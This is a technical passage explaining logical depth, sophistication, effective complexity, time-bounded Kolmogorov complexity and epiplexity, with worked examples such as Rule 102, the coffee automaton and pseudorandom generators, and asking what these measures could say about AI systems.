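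A short self-improving program is shallow at the start, whatever it may later become. Bennett calls an object ambitious if it makes a computer run a long computation that eventually ends. An ambitious object determines that computation but contains no evidence that anyone has carried it out. The depth of a short self-improving program therefore does not indicate what it will do when it runs.

The limit also fails for systems that take in outside data, because the data may already be deep. Bennett describes finding the pull-tab of a beer can outside a conference hotel. He argued that the pull-tab was so unlikely to exist without life and civilisation that it probably made the ground under it nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer. Human writing is evidence of the same history, so a language model trained on it may be much deeper than its training run alone could have made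 it.

### Work that serves no purpose

An object can be logically deep even if the work that produced it was pointless. Suppose a fixed rule scrambles a string of a million zeros a trillion times. If the rule has no shortcut, the result looks like noise, but a short program can produce it by repeating all the scrambling. Any much faster program would be hundreds of thousands of bits longer, because it would have to contain something close to a literal copy of the result. The scrambled string is therefore very deep, though it is of no use to anyone. If the starting string were a million coin flips and the scrambling were reversible, the result would almost certainly be shallow, because a literal copy would be close to its shortest description.

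Bennett would not see this as a mistake in the measure. He chose not to define complexity by what an object can do, because a dead body, a book and a fossil do nothing and still seem complex. He meant depth to detect evidence of a long history, and the scrambled string has such a history. But the objection is serious for the claim about AI, because a self-improving system could raise its depth for a year by scrambling a spare file while its ability stayed the same.

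Bennett calls a deep object "wise" if it is also useful, in the sense that having it makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects shallow. An endgame table is wise, at least about chess, because it lets people look up the results of many hard positions, whereas the scrambled string helps with almost nothing except itself. But the definition doesn't specify what counts as an interesting family, so it does not yet give a number for comparing two AI systems.

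### Capable programs that are shallow

The opposite case is a program that works very well and has hardly any depth. Sunehag's example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once by a fixed rule. Under the rule numbered 102, each cell's new value is the sum of its own value and its right-hand neighbour's, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Write aᵢ(t) for cell i after t steps and ⊕ for this kind of addition:

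aᵢ(t + 1) = aᵢ(t) ⊕ aᵢ₊₁(t)

The task is to find the value of one cell after T steps, where T is a power of two. The obvious program simulates every step. The answer depends on a triangle of earlier cells, so the program makes T(T + 1)/2 updates, or 524,800 for T = 1,024.

Two steps of the rule already show a pattern:

aᵢ(2) = aᵢ(0) ⊕ aᵢ₊₁(0) ⊕ aᵢ₊₁(0) ⊕ aᵢ₊₂(0) = aᵢ(0) ⊕ aᵢ₊₂(0)

The middle cell appears twice and cancels out. A jump of two steps therefore has the same form as a single step, but with a neighbour two cells away. Applying the argument to two such jumps gives a jump of four, and so on:

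aᵢ(2ⁿ) = aᵢ(0) ⊕ aᵢ₊₂ⁿ(0)

For T = 1,024, a program can now read the first and last of 1,025 cells and add them. On a machine that moves along the row one cell at a time, this takes about T steps, while the simulation takes about T² steps.

The new program is far better at the task, but it is so short that a literal copy is nearly its shortest description, so it is shallow. Replacing the simulator with it adds no depth. A system that replaced a huge computed table with a formula like this would improve but lose depth.

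Finding such a formula may take a lot of work, but the formula contains no record of the search. Someone who guessed it in a minute would have the same string as someone who worked on it for ten years. To count the search, Sunehag needs a separate measure, the depth of the task of producing a system with the required ability. He also measures depth relative to what a system already has stored, which changes the result again.

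### Whether anyone can measure depth

No program can compute depth for every string, just as none can compute K. Bennett notes that someone with enough time can prove that a deep string is deep by running every program for d steps and finding a shorter equivalent of each one that prints the string. For a million-bit string, that would mean running something like 2^1,000,000 programs. But it is generally impossible to prove that a shallow string is shallow, because that requires showing that some fast program for it has no much shorter equivalent. This means proving that the program itself has high K, which Chaitin's theorem rules out for long programs. A closed system with a short starting program is an exception, because its known origin gives an upper limit on its depth at a suitable significance level.

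Lower limits are harder to obtain for real systems. To show that a process leads to a deep result, one has to show that no equally simple process could have produced it faster. With Rule 102, for example, someone who knew only the simulation would have put the work at about T² steps, which is too high by a factor of roughly T. Bennett traces the general problem to the open question of whether P equals PSPACE, that is, whether every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory can also be solved in polynomial time. Until theorists know the answer, nobody can prove that a system's depth grows faster than a polynomial in the memory it uses.

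Bennett can prove that deep strings exist. Suppose programs are generated by random coin flips, and N is a length of more than a few thousand bits. A short program can run all of them for 2ᴺ steps and print the first N-bit string that they produce within that time with a probability below 2^(−N/2). Such a string must exist, because at most 2^(N/2) of the 2ᴺ possible strings can have a probability of 2^(−N/2) or more. The short program has about log₂(N) + c bits, where c is a constant, so without the time limit the string's probability is at least about 2^(−log₂(N) − c). Fast programs therefore contribute only a tiny share of that probability, and the string is 2ᴺ steps deep with a significance of about N/2 − log₂(N) − c bits. But running the short program would take exponential memory and even more time, so no physical system could produce a string this way.

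His argument for deep objects in the real world relies on cryptography. Most theorists believe that there are generators that stretch a short seed into a long string that no reasonably fast test can tell from random. If they are right, some efficient processes produce deep objects, even though nobody can quickly certify any single output. The argument covers only processes designed to have no shortcuts, so it gives no lower limit on the depth of a trained network's weights, where nobody knows how many shortcuts there are.

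Another approach, taken in *Feasible Depth*, is to weaken the definition by replacing general programs with finite-state machines, which have fixed memory, and separately with polynomial-time programs. In both versions, random and trivial sequences are still shallow and a slow growth law still holds, though for finite-state machines the law covers only those that lose no information. An AI system that can write and run any program is not restricted to finite-state computation, so a finite-state limit on growth would not apply to it.

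## Sophistication: complexity with the randomness removed

Logical depth keeps noise out of the score by counting running time, while sophistication does so by splitting a string's shortest description in two and counting only the part that holds the regularities. In this two-part code, the model describes a pattern that many strings could share, and the remaining bits identify one string that fits it. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to a library of reusable functions and the remaining bits to the code a programmer writes with it. The best library minimizes the combined length of library and code.

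Kolmogorov introduced the idea in the 1970s, using finite sets of strings as models. In the 1980s Moshe Koppel used functions instead and called the size of the model "sophistication". Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow later simplified Koppel's definition for finite strings.

### A biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads nine times out of ten, and a string x records a million flips, with a 1 for each of the 900,137 heads. One possible model of x is the set of all million-bit strings with exactly 900,137 ones. A program that lists this set needs a short fixed part and two 20-bit numbers, perhaps a few hundred bits in total. The set has roughly 2^469,000 members, so specifying the position of x in the list takes about 469,000 bits. By the counting argument, nearly every member has a complexity close to that, so x almost certainly has no description that is much shorter.

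The set of all million-bit strings is a slightly simpler model, but it leaves a full million bits to specify, far more than K(x). The set that contains only x leaves nothing to specify, but its description has to include all of x, which takes about 469,000 bits. Sophistication is the size of the smallest model whose two-part code is still close to the shortest description. For x, that is a few hundred bits at most:

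soph_s(x) = min { K(M) : x ∈ M and K(M) + log₂|M| ≤ K(x) + s }

Here M is a finite set, |M| is the number of its members, and K(M) is the length of the shortest program that lists them all and then stops. The significance level s sets how far the total may exceed K(x), as in the definition of depth.

If a model M meets this condition, x is a typical member of it, meaning that even given M, no description of x is much shorter than its position in the list. A much shorter description would combine with M to form an impossibly short program for x. *Sophistication as Randomness Deficiency* (Mota, Aaronson and colleagues, 2013) studies a "naive" version of sophistication that requires only typicality, and the two versions agree up to small terms.

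Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) point out in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* that the program for M has to stop. Otherwise, the model for any x could be the set of all strings with complexity up to K(x). A short program can list the members by running all programs of up to K(x) bits in parallel, but there is no point at which the list is known to be complete. A position in this list takes about K(x) bits, so the two-part code would be short enough, and every string would have a model with a very short program.

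The set of all million-bit strings is a good model for a million flips of a fair coin, because the flips have no shorter description than their position in that set. The program that describes this set needs only the length of the string. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* proves, for a closely related measure, that an incompressible string of n bits scores at most about log₂(n) plus smaller terms, where log₂(n) is about 20 for a million bits.

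Very regular strings also score low. The set containing only x always qualifies as a model, so sophistication never exceeds K(x) by more than a constant. The digits of pi therefore score at most a few thousand bits, and a chess endgame table scores no more than the length of the program that generates it.

### What a system has learned and what it has stored

Sophistication looks like the right measure for separating what a system has learned from what it has stored. Suppose someone appends a million coin flips to the file that holds a trained system. K rises by about a million bits, but sophistication hardly rises, because the best model of the old file, followed by "and then any million bits", is a good model of the new one. In a telephone directory, the model would cover alphabetical order, common surnames and the number format, while the individual numbers would be among the remaining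 bits.

The result also depends little on technical choices. Bédard's *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) describes three ways to choose among models of a given size: pick the model with the shortest two-part code, the one with the fewest members, or the one in which x is most typical. Nikolay Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi showed that the three criteria carry the same information, up to terms logarithmic in the string's length. Replacing sets with functions or probability distributions also changes the value only by logarithmic terms.

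Elmoznino and colleagues use the distinction to measure the new structure that appears when parts are combined. They compare the best model of the whole with the best models of its parts, and count the extra bits needed to describe the model of the whole given the models of the parts. Suppose two program fragments each contain the same block of code once. Turning the block into a function would not shorten either fragment alone, but it would shorten the combined program, so the joint library contains a function that neither fragment's library has. If the second fragment only uses functions already in the first fragment's library, the count is close to zero, even though there is more data. They used computable approximations of this count as a target to generate strings with nested patterns and images with visible hierarchical structure.

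### Who decides what is random

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd developed a similar measure, called effective complexity, independently of the work on sophistication. They describe it as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities. They model an object with a probability distribution, which they call an ensemble. The total information of an ensemble E is K(E) + H(E), where the entropy H(E) is roughly the average number of bits needed to single out one outcome. A good ensemble for x has a total close to K(x) and gives x about the same probability as a typical outcome. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among the good ensembles. For the biased coin, a good ensemble is "a million independent flips, each with a 90% chance of heads".

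Gell-Mann (2001), in *Simplicity and Complexity*, illustrates the idea with neckties. A tie with three repeating stripes has a much shorter description than a hand-painted one. He leaves soup and wine stains out of the description, but concedes that a dry cleaner would treat the stains as the regularity that matters and the pattern as incidental. Similarly, an engineer might treat the telephone numbers a language model has memorised as noise, while a privacy auditor would look for them.

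*Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content* (2022) objects to the whole concept, arguing that the effective complexity of a data set depends on what its investigators find interesting. For a string with no physical meaning, the value is close to zero, equal to K, or arbitrary, depending on the rule for selecting the regular part. *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) also grants that the measure depends on the "eye of the beholder", but notes that Gell-Mann and Lloyd proposed a rule that minimises the total information first, then the complexity of the ensemble.

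*Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* turns that rule into an exact definition and makes it optional to include the investigator's interests. A physicist who thinks a theory should explain why the fine-structure constant is about 1/137 can exclude every ensemble that does not predict a value near it, and will tend to find a higher effective complexity than a colleague who regards the number as an accident. Without such exclusions, effective complexity matches sophistication up to logarithmic terms, according to *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013). Some strings have an effective complexity of nearly their full length.

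But the investigator still has to choose the significance level, s, and that choice can determine the result. Antunes and colleagues construct infinitely many strings for which raising s by a small amount, independent of the string's length, cuts sophistication by at least three quarters of that length. No single value of sophistication is the correct one for such strings. Antunes and Fortnow had proposed an alternative called coarse sophistication, which adds s to the score as a penalty and takes the lowest total. This removes the need to choose s, but a slight change in the weight of the penalty can also change the result drastically.

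### Strings that nobody can point to

Strings of very high sophistication exist, and one proof of this shows why nobody has produced one. The proof fixes a length n and a limit k somewhat below it. It considers every set that a program of up to k bits can list before stopping, except those so large that the program and a string's position in the list would together take nearly n bits or more. The remaining sets are too few and too small to contain every n-bit string, and x is the first string they miss.

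One can compute x from just the number of programs that list an allowed set and stop, by running all the programs in parallel until that many have finished. This number takes about k bits, so K(x) is at most about k. To qualify, a model of up to k bits would therefore have to give a two-part code of at most about k + s bits, and x is in no such set if k is chosen well. So the sophistication of x is above k. The argument works for k as high as n − s minus a multiple of log₂(n), which is almost the whole length of the string.

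Finding x this way depends on knowing how many programs stop, which no program can compute in general. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that proofs are also limited. A proof that a string's sophistication is above some level would also prove that its K is above roughly that level, which Chaitin's theorem rules out beyond a constant.

Sophistication is harder to estimate than K. A better compression of the file can only lower the upper bound on K. Estimating sophistication, as Aaronson and colleagues note, requires searching for the best model and the best way to specify the file within it at the same time. A shorter description of the file can also rule out the model behind the previous estimate, so the estimate can rise as well as fall.

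### Coffee and cream

Even a perfect method of computing sophistication would return low values for almost everything that simple rules produce. Aaronson and colleagues encountered this problem while looking for a measure that rises and then falls as cream mixes into coffee. The cream and coffee start as separate layers and end as a uniform mixture. Both states are easy to describe, while the tendrils that form in between seem complex.

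The coffee automaton is a square grid in which each cell holds cream or coffee, with all the cream starting in the top half. At each step, a program P picks a random pair of neighbouring cells with different contents and swaps them. After T steps, the grid is in some state x. One model for x is the set of all states that P reaches after T steps with about the same probability as x. Describing this set takes only P, which has a constant length, and three short numbers, which are T, the size of the grid and the approximate probability. Nearly every state in the set is a typical member, so x almost certainly is too. Sophistication is therefore low at every stage, whether the layers are separate, partly mixed in tendrils or fully mixed.

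The argument works for any short program that uses chance. A self-improving system that started small and drew on a supply of true random bits could greatly increase its K by storing them, but its sophistication would almost certainly stay close to the length of its starting program. The argument doesn't cover a language model trained on outside data, because a program that reproduces the model by training it has to include that data, and so is not short.

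Aaronson and colleagues measured what they call apparent complexity. They replaced each cell with the average of the cells around it, rounded the averages to three levels (mostly coffee, mixed, mostly cream), and compressed the result with gzip. The compressed size rose and then fell, while that of the unblurred grid kept rising. The peak was proportional to the width of the grid, and the time to reach it was proportional to the number of cells.

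The rounding may have added some complexity of its own, because cells near the border between two levels flip from one to the other at random. The researchers saw the same rise and fall in a version where cream particles pass freely through one another, although they prove that apparent complexity never becomes large in that version. To reduce the effect of this flipping, they then used seven levels and let each cell move by one level if that made the file smaller.

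Apparent complexity also raises the dry cleaner's problem, since someone has to decide what to blur. Aaronson and colleagues defend averaging over neighbouring cells on physical grounds, arguing that particles affect only their neighbours and that observers see large features more easily than small ones. The weights of a neural network have no such obvious neighbours, so it is less clear what a safety team should blur.

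### Depth on the busy beaver scale

The low score for coffee follows from a more general connection between sophistication and logical depth. Koppel's *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication* describes sophistication as the amount of planning that went into a string and depth as its "evolvedness". He proved that for infinite strings the two are equivalent up to a constant, after a suitable translation. For finite strings, the translation has to turn a running time into a length in bits.

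The inverse of the busy beaver function converts running times into program lengths. The busy beaver function, BB(k), is the longest time that any program of up to k bits runs before halting. It grows faster than any computable function, because a computable upper bound on it would make it possible to decide which programs halt. Its inverse, bb(t), is the length of the shortest program that runs for at least t steps and then halts. The busy beaver depth of x is bb(depth_s(x)). Antunes and colleagues prove that it equals sophistication to within a constant multiple of log|x| in both the values and the significance levels.

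One direction is easy to see when the models are sets. If x has a good model M, then a nearly shortest program for x lists M and picks out the member at the right position. This takes hardly longer than listing M. The program that only lists M halts after that long, so the busy beaver depth of x is at most about the length of that program, which is the size of the model.

For the other direction, suppose a nearly shortest program for x has k bits and finishes no later than some halting program of l bits. Run all programs of k bits and of l bits in parallel. List the outputs of the k-bit programs in order of running time, and insert a marker whenever an l-bit program halts. There are at most 2ˡ markers, and x appears before the last of them. The strings between the markers on either side of x form a finite set. This set is a model of x that takes about l bits to describe, because counting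 markers is enough to find it. The two-part code is also short enough. At most 2^(k−j) of these sets can contain 2ʲ strings or more, so k − j bits are enough to pick one out and j more to find x in it.

On the busy beaver scale, all practical running times are tiny. A program of about 100 bits plus a constant can count to 10³⁰ and stop, so any string with a depth below 10³⁰ steps has a sophistication of at most about 100 bits, plus a constant and a multiple of the logarithm of its length. A century of computing is 36,525 times as long as a day but adds at most about 15 bits plus a constant. A string with a sophistication of a million bits would be so deep that no physical process could carry out the computation behind it.

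An object can therefore be very deep by everyday standards and have almost no sophistication. Gell-Mann gives the energy levels of atomic nuclei as an example. When he was a student, physicists expected the laws behind these levels to be extremely complex. They now believe that two simple theories determine the levels, but that the calculations are too elaborate for existing machines to do properly. In his terms, the levels have very little effective complexity and a great deal of logical depth.

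Sophistication and busy beaver depth no longer match if the logarithmic margins shrink to constants. Antunes and colleagues find infinitely many strings whose busy beaver depth is nearly their full length, while their sophistication stays below a bound that does not depend on length. This happens because the length of a two-part code doesn't count the information about where the model ends and the remaining bits begin. A sequence of k bits can be divided in k + 1 places, so there are more two-part codes of k bits than strings of k bits, and some two-part codes are shorter than the shortest ordinary program for the same string. Requiring every program to mark its own end fixes the undercount, but a constant margin is still too small. For infinitely many strings, sophistication then exceeds busy beaver depth by a fixed fraction of the string's length.

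Bédard finds another gap when the programs also receive an auxiliary string. The string may help determine which programs halt, and this affects the two measures differently. The equivalence therefore does not automatically extend to a measure that accounts for what a system's designers already know.

### Adding a time limit

Aaronson and colleagues suggested that limiting computing resources might solve two problems with sophistication. The limited version might be possible to compute, and the argument that keeps the coffee automaton's score low would no longer apply, because listing all the likely states of the grid takes far too long. But Finzi and colleagues show that the obvious way to add a time limit fails completely.

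Their proof uses Antunes and Fortnow's version of sophistication, in which the model is a program p and the remaining bits d are its input:

soph_s(x) = min { |p| : p is total, U(p, d) = x for some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + s }

A program is total if it halts on every input. For the biased coin, p would store the string's length and number of heads, and would print the string at position d in the list.

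If p did not have to be total, it could be an interpreter that runs d as a program. If d were the shortest program for x, the interpreter would print x, and the combined length of p and d would exceed K(x) only by the length of the interpreter. The same short interpreter would then serve as the model for every string. Requiring p to be total rules this out, because an interpreter never halts when its input is a program that runs forever.

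The obvious time-limited version replaces K(x) in the formula with K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Adding a timer to the interpreter makes it run d for at most t steps. It prints d's output if d finishes in time and 0 otherwise, so it always halts and is therefore total. The timed interpreter is i bits long.

For any string x, choose as d the shortest program that prints x within t steps, so that |d| = K^t(x). The interpreter runs d, d finishes in time, and the result is x. The combined length is

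|p| + |d| = i + K^t(x)

which is within the permitted K^t(x) + s whenever s is at least i. The interpreter therefore qualifies as a model of x, and the time-limited sophistication of x is at most i. Nothing in the argument depends on what x is. A million coin flips, an endgame table and the weights of a language model all score at most i, with everything specific to them in the remaining bits.

Finzi and colleagues state the result for all s ≥ 0, but their proof sketch covers only s ≥ i. The gap hardly matters for strings as long as a language model's weights, because an interpreter with a timer is short, so i is tiny by comparison. If the time limit depends on the length of x, the interpreter must also include that length, which adds a few dozen bits for a string trillions of bits long.

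The remaining bits may be a program that contains the regularities the model was supposed to hold, with the model acting only as its interpreter. Limiting the model's running time would not prevent this unless that limit were tighter than the limit on d, because an interpreter takes only somewhat longer than the program it runs. Finzi and colleagues base epiplexity on a different kind of model, which must assign probabilities to the data within the time limit.

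## Time-bounded measures: complexity for an observer with limited computing

Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication count every program as a possible description, even one that would run longer than the universe has existed. Designers cannot use such a program, so a measure of what they can understand should count only descriptions that somebody could run. K^t and Levin complexity account for the running time of the program that prints a string. Epiplexity limits the running time of the model an observer uses to predict data.

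### Deadlines and prices

The simplest restriction is a deadline. Time-bounded complexity ignores every program that takes more than t steps:

K^t(x) = min { |p| : U(p) prints x within t steps }

Levin complexity, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, has no deadline. It adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂(t) : U(p) prints x within t steps }

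K^t excludes any program that runs past a set time limit and adds nothing for time used within it. Levin's Kt adds one bit for every doubling of the running time. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) point out in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that someone must fix the time limit in advance to use K^t, while Kt weighs length and time together.

K^t for the first million digits of pi depends on the deadline. A deadline of a trillion steps rules out the slow series but leaves time for a faster formula, so K^t is a few thousand bits. With a deadline of two million steps, the formula would probably not finish, and as far as anyone knows, the shortest remaining program would have to contain the digits, which take about a million bits. Levin complexity has a single value because it adds a penalty for running time instead of setting a deadline. The slow series takes about 2^1,000,000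 steps, which adds a million bits to its program's length, while a trillion steps for a faster formula would add only 40 bits.

The rate of one bit per doubling of running time matches the time needed to find a program by trial and error. There are 2^ℓ programs of ℓ bits, so running each for t steps takes 2^ℓ × t steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that total is ℓ + log₂(t). Kt(x) is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time a blind search would need to produce x.

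Unlike K, both measures are computable. To find K^t(x), a computer can run every program up to about the length of x for t steps and note the shortest one that prints x. Aaronson, in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, calls such measures "merely" exponentially hard to compute. Chaitin's limit on proofs also no longer applies. If K^t(x) is above s, a formal system can prove it by checking what every program of up to s bits does in t steps. But most such proofs of high complexity would be too long for anyone to write down. For s = 300, the proof would have to cover about 4 × 10⁹⁰ programs.

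### Computational depth

Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, measure the "nonrandom" or "useful" information in a string by subtracting one kind of Kolmogorov complexity from another. In the version with a deadline, the computational depth of x is

K^t(x) − K(x)

which is the number of extra bits that a description needs if it has to run in time. A million coin flips score close to zero, because both terms are about a million. A million zeros score close to zero because both terms are small. The string of zeros that a fixed rule has scrambled a trillion times scores hundreds of thousands of bits at a deadline of a billion steps, since its short program is too slow to count. Computational depth therefore rewards pointless work, just as logical depth does.

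The two kinds of depth contain the same information in a different form. For logical depth, one fixes the number of extra bits, s, and looks for the shortest running time. For computational depth, one fixes the running time and looks for the fewest extra bits. It follows from the definitions that

depth_s(x) ≤ t exactly when K^t(x) − K(x) ≤ s

because both sides mean that some program for x has at most K(x) + s bits and finishes within t steps. Antunes, Matos and colleagues (2009), in *Depth as Randomness Deficiency*, work out the relation between versions of the two measures and derive them from a common idea, the amount by which a string falls short of looking random.

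Computational depth also has a counterpart to the slow growth law. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) shows that no efficient process can increase computational depth if some standard assumptions about hard problems are true, and that the result needs an assumption of this kind. The measure is still uncomputable because its formula contains plain K.

### A short program that nobody can find

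Bennett's argument for deep objects relied on pseudorandom generators, whose output no fast program can reliably tell from coin flips. Suppose that a generator's code takes 10,000 bits and that it stretches a random 256-bit seed to a million bits in ten million steps. Anyone with the seed can print the result using a program of about 10,256 bits, so for any deadline above ten million steps,

K^t(x) ≤ 10,256 + c

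where c is a small constant for joining the code to the seed. Levin complexity is at most 24 bits higher. Computational depth cannot exceed the same limit, and it is close to zero if the generator's code has little redundancy. By all these measures, the string is about a hundred times simpler than a million coin flips, or simpler still.

None of this helps an observer who doesn't have the seed. Trying every seed would take about 10⁷⁷ runs of the generator, far more than any computer could complete. If the generator is secure, no shortcut does much better, and the observer's best guess at each new bit is right about half the time. K^t limits the time a program takes to run, but not the time needed to find it. If a short program with a hidden seed produced an AI system's choices, the system could therefore have a low K^t even though all its choices looked random to its designers.

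### How hard it is to compute K^t

Anyone who could compute K^t quickly could break the generator. They would compute K^t for a million-bit string and answer "pseudorandom" if it was near 10,000 and "coin flips" if it was near a million. So if secure generators exist, K^t must be hard to compute for at least some strings.

Goldberg and colleagues review what is known about this problem. Deciding whether some program of at most s bits prints x within t steps is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, because anyone can check a proposed program by running it. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem. One-way functions are easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can reverse them with more than a negligible chance of success. Nobody knows whether the problem is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. Less is known about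 Levin complexity. The obvious algorithm for computing it takes exponential time, but nobody has proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a much closer connection. One-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard on average", for any polynomial deadline at least slightly longer than the string. This means that there is a fixed polynomial p such that every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong for at least a 1/p(n) share of n-bit strings. Most of modern cryptography, including secure private-key encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom generators, is possible exactly when one-way functions exist.

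One half of the proof builds a candidate one-way function out of K^t. The function takes a length ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program printed. Someone who could reliably reverse this function could find K^t(z) by looking for an input that produces (1, z), then (2, z), and so on. The first ℓ that works is the length of the shortest program that prints z within t steps. So if K^t is hard to compute, the function is hard to reverse at least some of the time, and a standard method turns it into a fully one-way function.

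The other half starts from the test that breaks a generator. An algorithm that is right for most strings might still fail on all of a generator's outputs, because they are a tiny share of all strings. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that stretches its seed only slightly and whose outputs are almost as varied as random strings. An algorithm that fails on few random strings then cannot fail on most of these outputs.

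The theorem is striking because rough estimates are easy. Nearly all strings are incompressible, so an algorithm that always answers with the string's length will almost always be close. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm only slightly more reliable than this could break every one-way function.

Later work extended the equivalence. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) gives a version for programs that can use randomness. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient algorithm generates strings that are hard, on average, to compress to almost their shortest possible length. None of these theorems specifically addresses the weights of a trained network. A safety team can still show that a system's K^t is low by producing a short,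 fast program that outputs it. If the team finds no such program, it has no general way to tell whether the system is complex or merely has a hidden seed.

### Models that have to give probabilities

A measure for a limited observer should classify the generator's output as noise. In *The First Law of Complexodynamics* (2011), Aaronson proposed such a measure, called "complextropy". The complextropy of a string x is roughly the length of the shortest fast program that samples from a set in which x looks typical to every other fast program. He limited the running time of both the sampling program and the programs that test whether x is typical. Without the first limit, the value would stay low for cream mixing into coffee, as sophistication does. Without the second, he expected the value to keep rising even after the cream had fully mixed, because a slow enough program could exploit details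 of x that no fast program would detect. He conjectured that complextropy would rise and then fall as the cream mixed, but did not prove it.

Finzi and colleagues base epiplexity on a similar idea. Their models are programs that can both draw a random sample and give the probability of any string x within T steps. The second requirement excludes the timed interpreter that made time-limited sophistication trivial. An interpreter can produce samples quickly by running random bits as a program, but to give the probability of x, it would have to account for all the programs that print x. If it could do this quickly, it could be used to tell the pseudorandom generator's outputs from coin flips, because each output would have a probability of at least about 2^−10,256, while nearly all strings of coin flips would have a far lower one.

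Let X be a source of data, such as a process that produces a new million-bit string each time. A model P needs log₂(1/P(x)) bits to single out the string x, so likely strings cost few bits and unlikely ones cost many. Write E for the average over the strings that the source produces. The best model, P*, is the one among those that run within T steps that makes the following sum smallest:

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

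Epiplexity is the first part of the sum for the best model, and time-bounded entropy is the second:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ]

For a million fair coin flips, the best model gives every string the same probability. The flips have a small constant epiplexity and about a million bits of time-bounded entropy. The biased coin splits much as it does under sophistication. A short model contains the bias, and all the remaining bits count as time-bounded entropy. A source that produces either 0101… or 1010… with equal chance scores low on both measures.

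Giving an observer more computing time never increases the total number of bits it needs to describe the same data, but it can change how those bits divide between epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues expect a larger time budget usually to raise epiplexity and lower time-bounded entropy, as the observer finds patterns in what used to look like noise. A very large budget can do the reverse if it gives the observer enough time to run a short brute-force program.

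### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 9 in Finzi and colleagues' paper covers pseudorandom output. Let G be a generator that stretches a random seed of k bits to n bits. Let ε be its insecurity, the largest amount by which any polynomial-time test is more likely to accept its output than a string of coin flips. For every observer limited to polynomial time,

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c and S ≤ c + nε

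For a million-bit output and a tiny ε, time-bounded entropy is about a million bits and epiplexity is a constant, just as for coin flips. The theorem describes what happens as seeds grow longer, so applying it to a 256-bit seed assumes that ε is tiny for every test the observer can run.

The proof shows that any fast model that compresses the generator's outputs well could be used as a test to break the generator. Suppose a fast model P describes some n-bit strings in at least j bits fewer than n. Each of these strings has a probability of at least 2^−(n−j) under P. Probabilities add up to 1, so there are at most 2^(n−j) such strings, or a share of 2^−j of all n-bit strings. Since the generator is secure, its outputs fall among them with a probability of at most 2^−j + ε. Summing this for j from 1 to n gives an average saving of at most 1 + nε bits, so time-bounded entropy is nearly n. The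 model that treats all strings as equally likely has a total of only n + c bits, so almost none of the total can be epiplexity.

This result holds only if the seed is random. If X always produced the same pseudorandom string, the best model could store the seed. Epiplexity could then be as high as about 10,256 bits, and time-bounded entropy would be close to zero.

Theorem 10 shows that some sources have more than constant epiplexity. If one-way functions are secure even against efficient algorithms that come with extra stored information, there is a series of sources X_n, each producing strings of n bits, for which

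S(X_n) ≥ a log₂(n)

for some constant a > 0 and all large n. For a string of a million bits, log₂(n) is only about 20. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this is very modest compared with the growth they estimate for some natural data.

The proof uses sources with secret keys. Each source draws m random bits and adds the result of applying a pseudorandom function to them. Such a function looks like a randomly chosen one to anyone without its m-bit key. A model that contains the key can predict the second part exactly, for a total of about 2m bits. A model without the key could do nearly as well for only a tiny share of keys, because otherwise it could be used to tell the function apart from a random one. There are only about 2m models of up to log₂(m) bits, so for nearly every key they all fail, and the best model must be longer than log₂(m) bits. The bound is logarithmic because the proof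 assumes only that each model's share of keys shrinks faster than any polynomial. If the share shrank exponentially, the same argument would give a far higher bound.

These sources also show a weakness in the definition. Finzi and colleagues describe epiplexity as the structure that a bounded observer can extract from data. But for nearly every key, the best model predicts the source far better than chance, and an efficient observer could discover such a model by watching the source only if it broke the pseudorandom function. The definition includes every model that the observer could run, even one it could never find. It counts the length of a key stored in the model, but not the computation needed to find that key.

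### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search all programs for the best model, so Finzi and colleagues search only neural networks. The space needed to store a network's weights can greatly overstate what the network has learned, for example when a huge network has trained on very little data. So they describe the training run instead, since anyone who can repeat it will get the same weights.

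Their first estimator relies on prequential coding, which compresses data with a network while the network is still learning from it. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the first batch of data, and both copies then train on that batch. This repeats for each later batch. The better the network predicts a batch, the fewer bits the batch takes, so the length of the whole message is the area under the training loss curve. By the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network.

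To estimate the part that belongs to the network, the researchers subtract the number of bits that the final network would need for the same data. What remains is the area under the loss curve above the final loss:

Σ ( log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_final(Zᵢ) )

where Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on batch Zᵢ. Suppose that the loss averages 4 bits per token, or word fragment, over a billion tokens, and ends at 3.5. The estimate is then about 500 million bits. With random data the loss never falls, and with very simple data it falls almost at once, so the area is small in both cases.

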